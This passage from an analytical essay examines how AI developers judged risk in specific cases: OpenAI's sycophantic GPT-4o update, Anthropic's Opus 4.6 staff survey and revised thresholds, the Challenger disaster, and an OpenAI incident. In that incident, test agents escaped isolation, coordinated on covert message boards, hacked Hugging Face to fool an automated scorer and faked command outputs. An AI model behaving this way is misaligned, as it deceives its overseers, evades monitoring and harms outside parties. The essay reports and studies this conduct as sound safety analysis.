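The wording also leaves the signers' estimates of the risk unclear. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% could both have signed. The Decoder points out that the letter asks for the ability to brake, not for a pause, and that the signers disagree with each other. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, complained that the letter played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as much as experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agrees that the letter is deliberately vague about the dangers, but thinks this was the right way to attract signatures.

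#### What insiders expect from AI

Surveys show that insiders expect greater advances in AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of the employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

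This measures expected capability, not risk. A more powerful system can do more harm, but an employee who expects rapid progress may also expect better safeguards. Employees have an interest in believing that their company's technology will succeed, so their high expectations could result from commitment.

One result does concern a possible harm. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. If employees were explaining away AI's effect on jobs, we might expect the link to be weaker among them. But mass unemployment would result from many companies' decisions, so people can accept that it may happen without admitting that their own product is faulty.

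In other surveys, experts are more positive about AI's effects than the public. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that 84% of AI experts were positive about AI's effect on medical care, compared with 44% of the US public. On jobs, the figures were 73% and 23%. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Selection, learning and rationalization could each explain the gaps between experts and the public.

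### Future AI and the system just released

A person can fear future AI and think today's products are safe without contradiction. In a comment on the letter, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace of development isn't yet dangerous but could become so as AI speeds up research. He may be right, and it would be unfair to treat calm about current systems as a sign of bias.

The two judgments also depend on different evidence. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to analyze arguments about AI from interviews on a popular podcast. They found that guests who disagreed about existential risk seldom disagreed about current facts, and differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what. Someone's view of AI in ten years is therefore a poor guide to how fairly they would read last week's test results.

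Dissonance theory suggests how a person could be frank about the dangers of AI in general but lenient about a particular system. A general warning need not conflict with a decision to release a model, especially if the person blames the danger on competition. The warning can even support the decision, because someone who thinks the race to build AI is dangerous may conclude that a careful company should lead it. Similarly, a member of the hospital committee could sign a national letter about the dangers of medical AI and still explain away the nurse's report.

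This is only a prediction, and the comments on the letter are weak evidence for it. Most of them are about future AI or the race between companies, but so was the letter. Some were about the commenters' own companies or new models. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely, and Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that new models were significantly increasing the consequences of misuse every couple of weeks.

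People who say nothing about a particular product's risks may also be concealing what they know. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, The Hill reported. An employee who warns about a recent release might breach such an agreement, but signing a letter about the future of humanity doesn't require revealing any test results.

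Insiders sometimes criticize specific systems or uses. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of their AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. But they were objecting to a proposed use, not reassessing something they had approved. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After those hacks, the danger would have been hard to deny. The IBM developers' criticisms of their own safeguards are better evidence of frankness, because the developers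 spoke in confidential interviews and no public incident had forced them to be critical.

Researchers could test whether engineers are lenient toward their own company's AI by surveying engineers at several companies anonymously. The survey would ask how likely each company's latest model is to have a serious fault and how dangerous AI will be over the next decade. Engineers might agree about the next decade but rate their own company's model as safer than outsiders do. That could be because they know more about the model, so the study would also need estimates from colleagues who had seen the same test results but had no part in the release.

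## How two AI release decisions were justified

Until someone runs such a survey, the best evidence of how developers judge their own new models is the reasons they publish for releasing them. Two cases are unusually well documented. OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. In February 2026, Anthropic relied on a small staff survey to conclude that its newest model couldn't do the work of a junior AI researcher. The companies wrote most of these records themselves, so we know what they did and the reasons they gave, but not what the decision-makers privately believed.

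### The GPT-4o update

The update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes users' reports that the model endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication and praised another who claimed to hear radio signals through the walls.

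OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company had checked the update. Automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model to see how it behaved. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

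The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and discouraged it in the published rules for its models, but no test in the release process measured it.

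OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but decided to launch it because users had responded positively. It later described the launch as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

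#### What the user test could show

User approval was poor evidence that the update wasn't sycophantic, because people often like flattery. Suppose OpenAI had started with a 10% estimate that the update was harmfully sycophantic, and that users would like a sycophantic update 90% of the time and a sound one 60% of the time. Learning that users liked the update should then have raised the estimate to about 14%. If testers were three times as likely to feel that something was off when the model was sycophantic, their comments should have raised it further, to 33%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a result that looks like a reason to launch can be a slight reason for concern.

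The user test also wasn't independent of the training. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings. A model trained to get good ratings will probably get them in a test too. Anyone who treated the test as separate confirmation was partly counting the same evidence twice, as the participants in the truck-valve experiment did with their initial optimism.

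Rationalization is one possible explanation for the launch. The decision-makers may have wanted to release the update and picked the evidence that supported it, or they may have made an honest error by trusting numbers more than vague impressions. To tell these apart, we would need to know what OpenAI did with updates that had bad numbers but happy testers. If it launched those too, it was favouring whichever evidence supported a launch, whereas holding them back would mean it trusted numbers more.

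OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had found an update slightly off. If they said this about most updates, including ones that turned out fine, the warning was weak and looks important only in hindsight.

Georgetown Law points to other possible causes. Companies have an incentive to make products that users enjoy, and the Financial Times had reported earlier that month that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. This suggests pressure to release quickly but doesn't show that the pressure affected this update. Georgetown Law also asks who authorized the release, which OpenAI's explanation leaves out.

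The quick withdrawal is evidence against escalation of commitment, but users were posting examples of the fault in public, and OpenAI had the previous version ready to restore. The hospital committee would find it much harder to reverse its decision, because the wards have dropped their manual checks.

#### The promised changes

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if user tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

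The first promise directly addresses what went wrong in April. But it would have stopped the update only if someone had judged "slightly off" serious enough to block it, and OpenAI's staff still make that judgment. Executives in the study of failing products ignored some of their own stopping rules. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

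### The Opus 4.6 staff survey

Anthropic's decision concerned a threshold that its policy had already defined. A model would cross this threshold, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic worried that such models could speed up AI development until the company's methods for assessing risk no longer worked. Once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would need a specified level of security and a written argument that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals.

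Anthropic described its tests in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical document released with the model. Staff teams assessed the model, another internal team criticized their findings, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy made the release decision.

Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests. In one, it used an experimental setup to make a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model scored 0.612 on a set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic confidently rule out the threshold. Passing these tests didn't show that the model could replace a researcher, who also has to manage vague projects that last for weeks. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

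This reasoning is sound for any single test, but if every test stops counting once the model passes it, no test can ever show that the model has crossed the threshold. The team behind the Finnish claims tool had a similar problem, because no failure could count against the tool. Anthropic also hadn't decided beforehand what survey result would rule the threshold out. It said only that it would broadly expect a model past the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all areas of work.

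The survey asked whether better software around Opus 4.6 could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five people who had given the latter two answers. It explained that several of them had given other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the company, each of the five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

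Anthropic published the original split in the system card, so readers could see that the answers had changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, gave only the final result, that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. It rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low.

#### Checking only the alarming answers

A survey is biased if its organizers follow up only the answers that imply high risk, even if everyone involved is sincere. Suppose 20 people take a similar survey. Ten believe the model could replace a researcher and ten don't, but two people in each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The survey still shows ten on each side, because the mistakes cancel out.

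If the company contacts only the ten who ticked "yes", it will find the two who meant "no" and correct their answers, changing the result to eight to twelve. Both corrections are right, but the total is now less accurate because nobody looked for the two people who ticked "no" and meant "yes".

The same happens without any pressure if people are unsure. If three in ten change their minds whenever someone asks them to think again, and the company asks only those who said "yes", ten "yes" answers fall to seven after one conversation and about five after two.

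Anthropic had a good reason to look for inconsistent answers, but it could have looked for them on both sides. Staff estimated that the model had increased their productivity by between 30% and 700%. Someone who reported a very large gain but thought the model was unlikely to replace a junior researcher may also have misunderstood a question. Speaking to all 16 people would have taken only 11 more conversations.

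This resembles a committee that checks for loose sensors only when the scores look bad, but it doesn't prove motivated reasoning. Survey teams often query answers that stand out, and these five people were in the minority. If Anthropic would also have queried five unusually reassuring answers, then it queried these out of a habit of checking outliers rather than a wish for a particular result.

The company also had less reason to want a particular answer than it might seem, because it already had the security that the threshold required and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 soon after the launch. Declaring that the model had crossed the threshold would have attracted attention but might not have changed much else.

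#### METR's review

METR, which had run the trials of programmers' productivity, reviewed this part of the risk report and identified several problems with the survey (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). The most serious was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, all would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that none believed the model met the threshold. A 40% chance of having such a model within three months would not support a rating of very low risk.

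The wording may also have influenced respondents. The survey began by telling them that Anthropic would use it to help rule the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, given the errors it had found in its own trial. It added that AI could greatly speed up research without entirely replacing researchers, for example if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

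METR thought that the follow-up conversations could have biased the answers, because people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to believe there was strong pressure in this case, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five people had never directly answered the question again. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different", but had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review, but left it out of an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

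Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6, and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

Those months of use could not have supported Anthropic's decision in February, because they came after it. The company seems to have reached the right conclusion on evidence too weak to establish it. The same survey would have given equally weak support to a conclusion that turned out to be wrong.

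Anthropic had considerable control over METR's review. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto publication. It did neither, and METR could have disclosed any redactions. METR was also free to say that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. This made the veto less dangerous, though it could still have discouraged criticism.

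### What Anthropic changed later

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, described in an April 2026 system card. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, quotes the results. This time the company did not contact the respondents to clarify their answers.

| Survey | Unlikely within three months | Likely, or an even chance, within three months | Already possible | No direct answer |
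|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, first answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, after follow-up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, first answers | 13 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Leaving the answers alone removed the one-sided correction. But Anthropic added that it suspected the numbers would fall if it asked people to clarify, as the numbers had for Opus 4.6. That earlier drop is weak support, because nobody had asked the people who said "unlikely" whether they wanted to change their answers, so the follow-up could only lower the numbers.

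The table also supports METR's doubts about the survey. Mythos Preview was a much more capable model than Opus 4.6, but about the same share of people initially thought it could replace a junior researcher (5 of 18, compared with 5 of 16 for Opus 4.6). With samples this small, chance could hide a real increase. Staff may also expect more from a junior researcher as they get used to better models.

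In *Claude Mythos: The System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to how Anthropic used such evidence. The results were consistent with the model being unable to replace a researcher, but he thought the company should have asked whether they ruled out that it could. That standard is much harder to meet, and a survey with "<50%" as its lowest answer could never meet it.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of a new internal model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the company now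 also scored how well models could substitute for its researchers, with Mythos Preview getting 54.8% and the new internal model 62.8%.

Anthropic raised its own risk rating, which a company that always explained away bad news wouldn't have done. But METR still read some of the evidence less favourably than Anthropic did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). METR had said that the Opus 4.6 argument overlooked this kind of change, a large acceleration without full automation.

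The terms of review also changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms, which gave Anthropic a veto that it didn't use. For the November reviews, METR had much more access to internal data, and it reports that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could therefore reach a better-informed judgment, but readers can verify less of it.

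### Changing the thresholds

Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 by two different standards in the same month. In the system card, it compared the model with an entry-level researcher and placed it in a "gray zone", where it was hard to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic expected that models in the near future would probably be able to cross that threshold. In its risk report, the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company used a much higher standard, which was whether a model could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI. It said Opus 4.6 was "far from" being able to fully automate research in such fields.

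Both statements can be true, since a model that could replace a junior researcher might be nowhere near replacing a top team. But the second sounds more reassuring mainly because it holds the model to a higher standard. The August report's contents list shows that Anthropic had again revised its thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

A biology test is a simpler example. Anthropic asked experts to use its models to plan how to make a virus that is difficult to construct, and counted up to 18 critical failures in each plan. It originally said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important signal of increasing capability. After further analysis and consultation with experts, it lowered this threshold to 1.8 because it thought the new figure better represented the obstacles people would face. The average was 8.4 failures with Opus 4, 5.6 with Opus 4.5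 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, although the groups had different amounts of time. All three averages were above both thresholds, so the change didn't affect the conclusion about Opus 4.6. But a future model could now average three failures, which would have met the original threshold, without meeting the new one.

#### The company's reasons and the critics' charge

Anthropic explained in the system card for Opus 4.5 that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its thresholds. Models were doing well on the early tests, and parts of the thresholds were uncertain or needed more sophisticated measurement. It therefore promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that following its policy wouldn't depend on a subjective judgment about capability. The new risk reports also cover safeguards, which is an improvement because the same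 model is more dangerous with weak safeguards than with strong ones.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz described the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In his post on the August report, he predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He warned people to "expect rationalizations" when companies rush to release models.

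He thinks companies should be able to relax thresholds, because otherwise they would avoid writing strict ones. But he wants much stronger evidence for a change that affects a pending decision, and thinks developers should sometimes follow a rule even when it now looks foolish. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold, even when it technically hadn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release.

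#### Were the reasons stated early?

A company may relax a threshold because it has learned something or because it is rationalizing. One way to tell which is to check whether it gave its reasons before any model came close to the threshold. Suppose the hospital's rule is to suspend its system after three missed patients in a month. After two misses, the committee raises the limit to six because the hospital now has twice as many patients. The change looks like learning if the committee had written a year earlier that the limit should rise with the number of patients. If it thought of this only after the second miss, the reason may still be good, but an outside reviewer should examine it more carefully.

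Anthropic's risk reports do fairly well on this test. In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on Opus 4, which it judged to be below the threshold, and said it expected to need this kind of evidence for models that crossed it. Anthropic therefore developed the idea before needing it. But the pilot was practice for what Anthropic would do after a model crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did not use it to argue for a higher threshold.

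The justification for the higher AI research standard is weaker. The standard wasn't entirely new, because the older policy already had a further threshold for models that dramatically accelerated AI progress. But Anthropic's complaint about measurement came only one release earlier, when its models were already close to the limits of the tests. Measurement being difficult also doesn't explain why the standard should go up. A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold could just as well assume that it has. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it gave Opus 4 stronger protections against misuse for biological weapons because it couldn't rule out the need for them.

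This test can't settle the matter alone, because companies write thresholds for models that don't exist yet, and some mistakes become visible only when a model gets close to them. An early reason can also be too vague to help, since a company that lists enough doubts in advance can use one of them to justify almost any change. The reason should be specific enough to predict which way the threshold will move and roughly how far. No one could have predicted 1.8 failures instead of 4.5 from a general warning that biological risks are hard to measure.

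## How warnings and incidents were evaluated

People can overlook a warning without having any decision of their own to defend. The sociologist Diane Vaughan made the best-known argument for this in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger. She attributed the fatal misjudgment more to routine, rules and blocked information than to individual self-justification.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because a rubber ring failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. All seven people on board died. Hot gas had damaged these rings on several earlier flights, which the design wasn't supposed to allow. Each time, engineers and managers studied the damage, concluded that a margin of safety remained, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. Once they had accepted some damage, slightly more no longer alarmed them. Vaughan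 called this the normalization of deviance.

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and the company's managers then withdrew the objection. The officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection.

Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures. They worked under pressure to keep to a schedule, in an organisation that divided knowledge among many offices. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on her work to argue that AI developers are repeating old mistakes. It points out that some people at NASA and its contractors knew of the danger, but the organisation failed to combine what they knew.

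Blocked information can produce a low estimate even if everyone reasons perfectly. In the hospital example, three warnings raised the probability of a serious fault from 10% to 75%. Suppose three committee members each hear about one of those warnings and don't share what they heard. Each correctly arrives at 25%, so nobody reaches the 50% at which the hospital would suspend the system.

Vaughan's account and self-justification lead to different predictions about newcomers. If the committee members are defending their own choice, a doctor who joins later should worry more about missed patients than they do. But if the hospital has come to treat misses as routine, she will learn from its forms and her colleagues that a few each month are normal, and will soon worry as little as everyone else.

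The remedies differ too. Replacing the committee's chair may reduce self-justification, but a new chair who gets the same incomplete reports will probably make the same mistake. An outside reviewer might also make it if the hospital has already recorded every miss as "expected". Vaughan's account implies changes to what staff must report, who receives the reports, and who has to prove their case. The night before the launch, the engineers in effect had to prove that flying was unsafe, when the managers should have had to prove that it was safe. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety roles and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually criticize everything.

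Both accounts can be true of the same person. For example, a manager who has accepted damage on five flights is following a routine and also has a reason to defend those five decisions.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full capabilities, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. Nearly everything the public knows about how staff handled the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI's August technical report.

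In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents that should have been working separately left notes for each other. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

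Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded an internal software service, making it unavailable. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took the service offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

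Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they connected the attack to their own agents. Forlini (2026) emphasizes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned what its agents had done about a week after the fact.

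Each missed warning has three obvious explanations. The information may not have reached the people who could act on it, they may have misunderstood it, or they may have explained it away.

| Warning | Did not reach the decision-makers | Misunderstood | Explained away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's observations in late May | Supported: leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board | Possible, but the team's view of what it saw isn't public | No direct evidence |
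| Alert on 27 June | Ruled out for the responders, who found the message board, but supported for the leaders | Possible | Possible, because OpenAI gives no reason for letting the run continue |
| Outage on 4 and 5 July | Partly supported: leaders lacked the earlier findings | Supported by OpenAI's own account | No direct evidence |

#### The decision on 27 June

The responders had identified what the agents were doing, so missing information can't fully explain why they let the run continue. They may not have known how serious the activity was, because OpenAI found signs of administrator-level control only after the outage.

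They also had an innocent explanation available. ExploitGym tests hacking, so agents that behave like hackers might look like a sign that the test is working. Someone could honestly believe this and be wrong, or accept it too quickly because stopping the run would be inconvenient.

To tell these apart, an investigator would need the responders' messages from that day. It would also help to know whether they had stopped other runs on similar evidence, and whether anyone would have blamed them for a delay. Strictly speaking, self-justification also requires an earlier choice to defend, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the on-call staff helped set up the test.

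#### The repairs in July

The published record is clearer about the outage. In its summary post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it hadn't yet understood what the message board and the internet access implied about containing its models. The leaders in charge of the response didn't know the board existed, although responders had found it eight days earlier.

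They treated the problem as a software bug and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but the agents still tended to look for ways around their restrictions. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it replaced a broken sensor and put its system back into use without checking whether the model also misread data from working sensors.

Vaughan's account fits this part of the story well. Each group saw a different piece of the problem and dealt with that piece. If a finding can get lost within eight days, an organisation can badly underrate a risk even when nobody is defending an earlier decision.

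#### A warning that reached the executives

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening paragraphs of a New York Times article published on 29 September 2026. They describe emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the attack. The employees worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the Times, executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

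They were right about a gap in monitoring. OpenAI had tools that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it acknowledges that it didn't run them on the evaluations that led to the attack.

This warning did reach senior executives, and nothing in their reported reply suggests that they misunderstood it. It also isn't clear that they explained it away by coming to believe that the existing monitoring was good enough. They may have estimated the risk correctly and accepted it to meet a deadline. The reply is evidence that the schedule mattered more to them than the warning, but not of how dangerous they thought the tests were. The emails were about monitoring in general, so they don't show that the executives knew about the message board.

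### The two reports

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on its investigation of the incident. It had also asked outside researchers to study how the agents behaved, and they published their 91-page study the same day.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their work in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth, and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. They were not paid, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

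OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the observations in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The alert on 27 June and the outage fell inside the period, but none of the seven agreed questions covered how staff had responded to them. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, of its own investigation and of its planned repairs.

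As a result, readers can learn a lot from the independent study about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but almost nothing about why people failed to stop them. They have to rely on the organisation whose decisions are in question for that.

#### Where the accounts differ

The two reports describe the agents' motives differently. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers. OpenAI's summary post also acknowledges that most of the agents already had the answers.

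A model that spends days trying to deceive its examiner is more worrying than one that breaks a test's rules by looking up an answer, because it might also try to deceive the people who monitor it. The investigators found that the agents talked about fooling the automated scorer, not humans.

The reports also give different impressions of how far readers can trust the agents' records. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found faked outputs in at least 96 of the records they received, although all the cases they found were small tests. Both statements could be true if the agents faked a command's output and the log accurately recorded the fake. But someone who read only OpenAI's report would probably have more confidence in the records.

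OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that resulted from a rare combination of impossible test questions, very persistent models, and messages that led agents away from their tasks. That may be true of the attack as a whole, but OpenAI's report also describes agents increasingly probing their surroundings during training, and sharing information without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during tests. If the causes are common, a company that treats the attack as an outlier will underestimate the chance of another.

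OpenAI was also frank about some of its failures. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a summary post the same day it admitted error more clearly, writing that they "should have". The company also stopped using the model behind most of the attack and delayed its largest planned training run. It therefore didn't simply escalate its commitment, although the harm was already public by then.

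#### Why OpenAI limited access

The investigators couldn't test the internal model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is consistent with OpenAI having shut the model down on 25 July, four days before it agreed the terms of the study. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed details of the model's training and limited the study to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the investigators' private report.

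OpenAI became more open over time. It had planned a single two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out problems with the data. The first batch contained about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. The final batch came from a much simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages to their senders and estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

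The additional records made a big difference. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during the last visit. If the study had ended after two days, it would probably have been misleading, even though it was independent.

Jackson and Ford accept that there could be good reasons for the limits, such as the size of the task and the lack of time. They object that the company with the most to lose chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Fortune (2026) reports that similar criticism resurfaced in September, after researchers found signs that OpenAI had known about another episode, involving agents on a German wiki, and apparently hadn't disclosed it.

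The investigators had incentives too. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, as Anthropic could when METR reviewed its staff survey. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

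#### Using a model to read the records

*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the volume of the agents' records to about 10,000 novels. The three investigators couldn't read all the material in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation.

These AI analysts made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one example Albergotti describes, an analyst failed to clearly identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. Another analyst then suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which was a message board the agents had set up without permission.

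Such summaries could make the agents seem better behaved than they were. Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries might also exaggerate the agents' skill and coordination, which would make the incident look more alarming. They couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the model, though they found no specific case of it. But without AI, they could have examined only a tiny part of the evidence in the time they had.

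#### Who could find out more

The outside study didn't examine whether anyone at OpenAI had explained away a warning. OpenAI is best placed to answer that question, and it said in August that it was still reviewing how staff had handled the early signals. When it first disclosed the attack in July, OpenAI (2026) said that its Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would oversee the review. The committee's members are less directly involved than the staff who ran the test, but they belong to the organisation under review.

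Public authorities may learn more. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. Messages from 27 June would be much better evidence than an explanation written two months later, when its authors knew about the attack and might have formed new reasons for their decisions.

### A rule for stopping

When responders receive one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Previously, they had to be convinced that stopping was necessary.

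Vaughan's account suggests this type of remedy, which could also limit rationalization. If the rule had existed in June and the alert had counted as severe, the responders should have paused the run, because they had established that the agents' activity was real.

Under OpenAI's rule, someone still has to decide which alerts are severe and what counts as a false alarm. A responder could reason that hacking is normal in a hacking test and close the alert within five minutes. The rule would be harder to get around if it listed specific events, such as any contact between agents that should be isolated, and required a pause whatever the explanation.

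The company is also working on tools that would stop a run automatically if nobody responds. These would help with a missed alert, but not with one that a responder has seen and dismissed.

### When a hospital had to investigate

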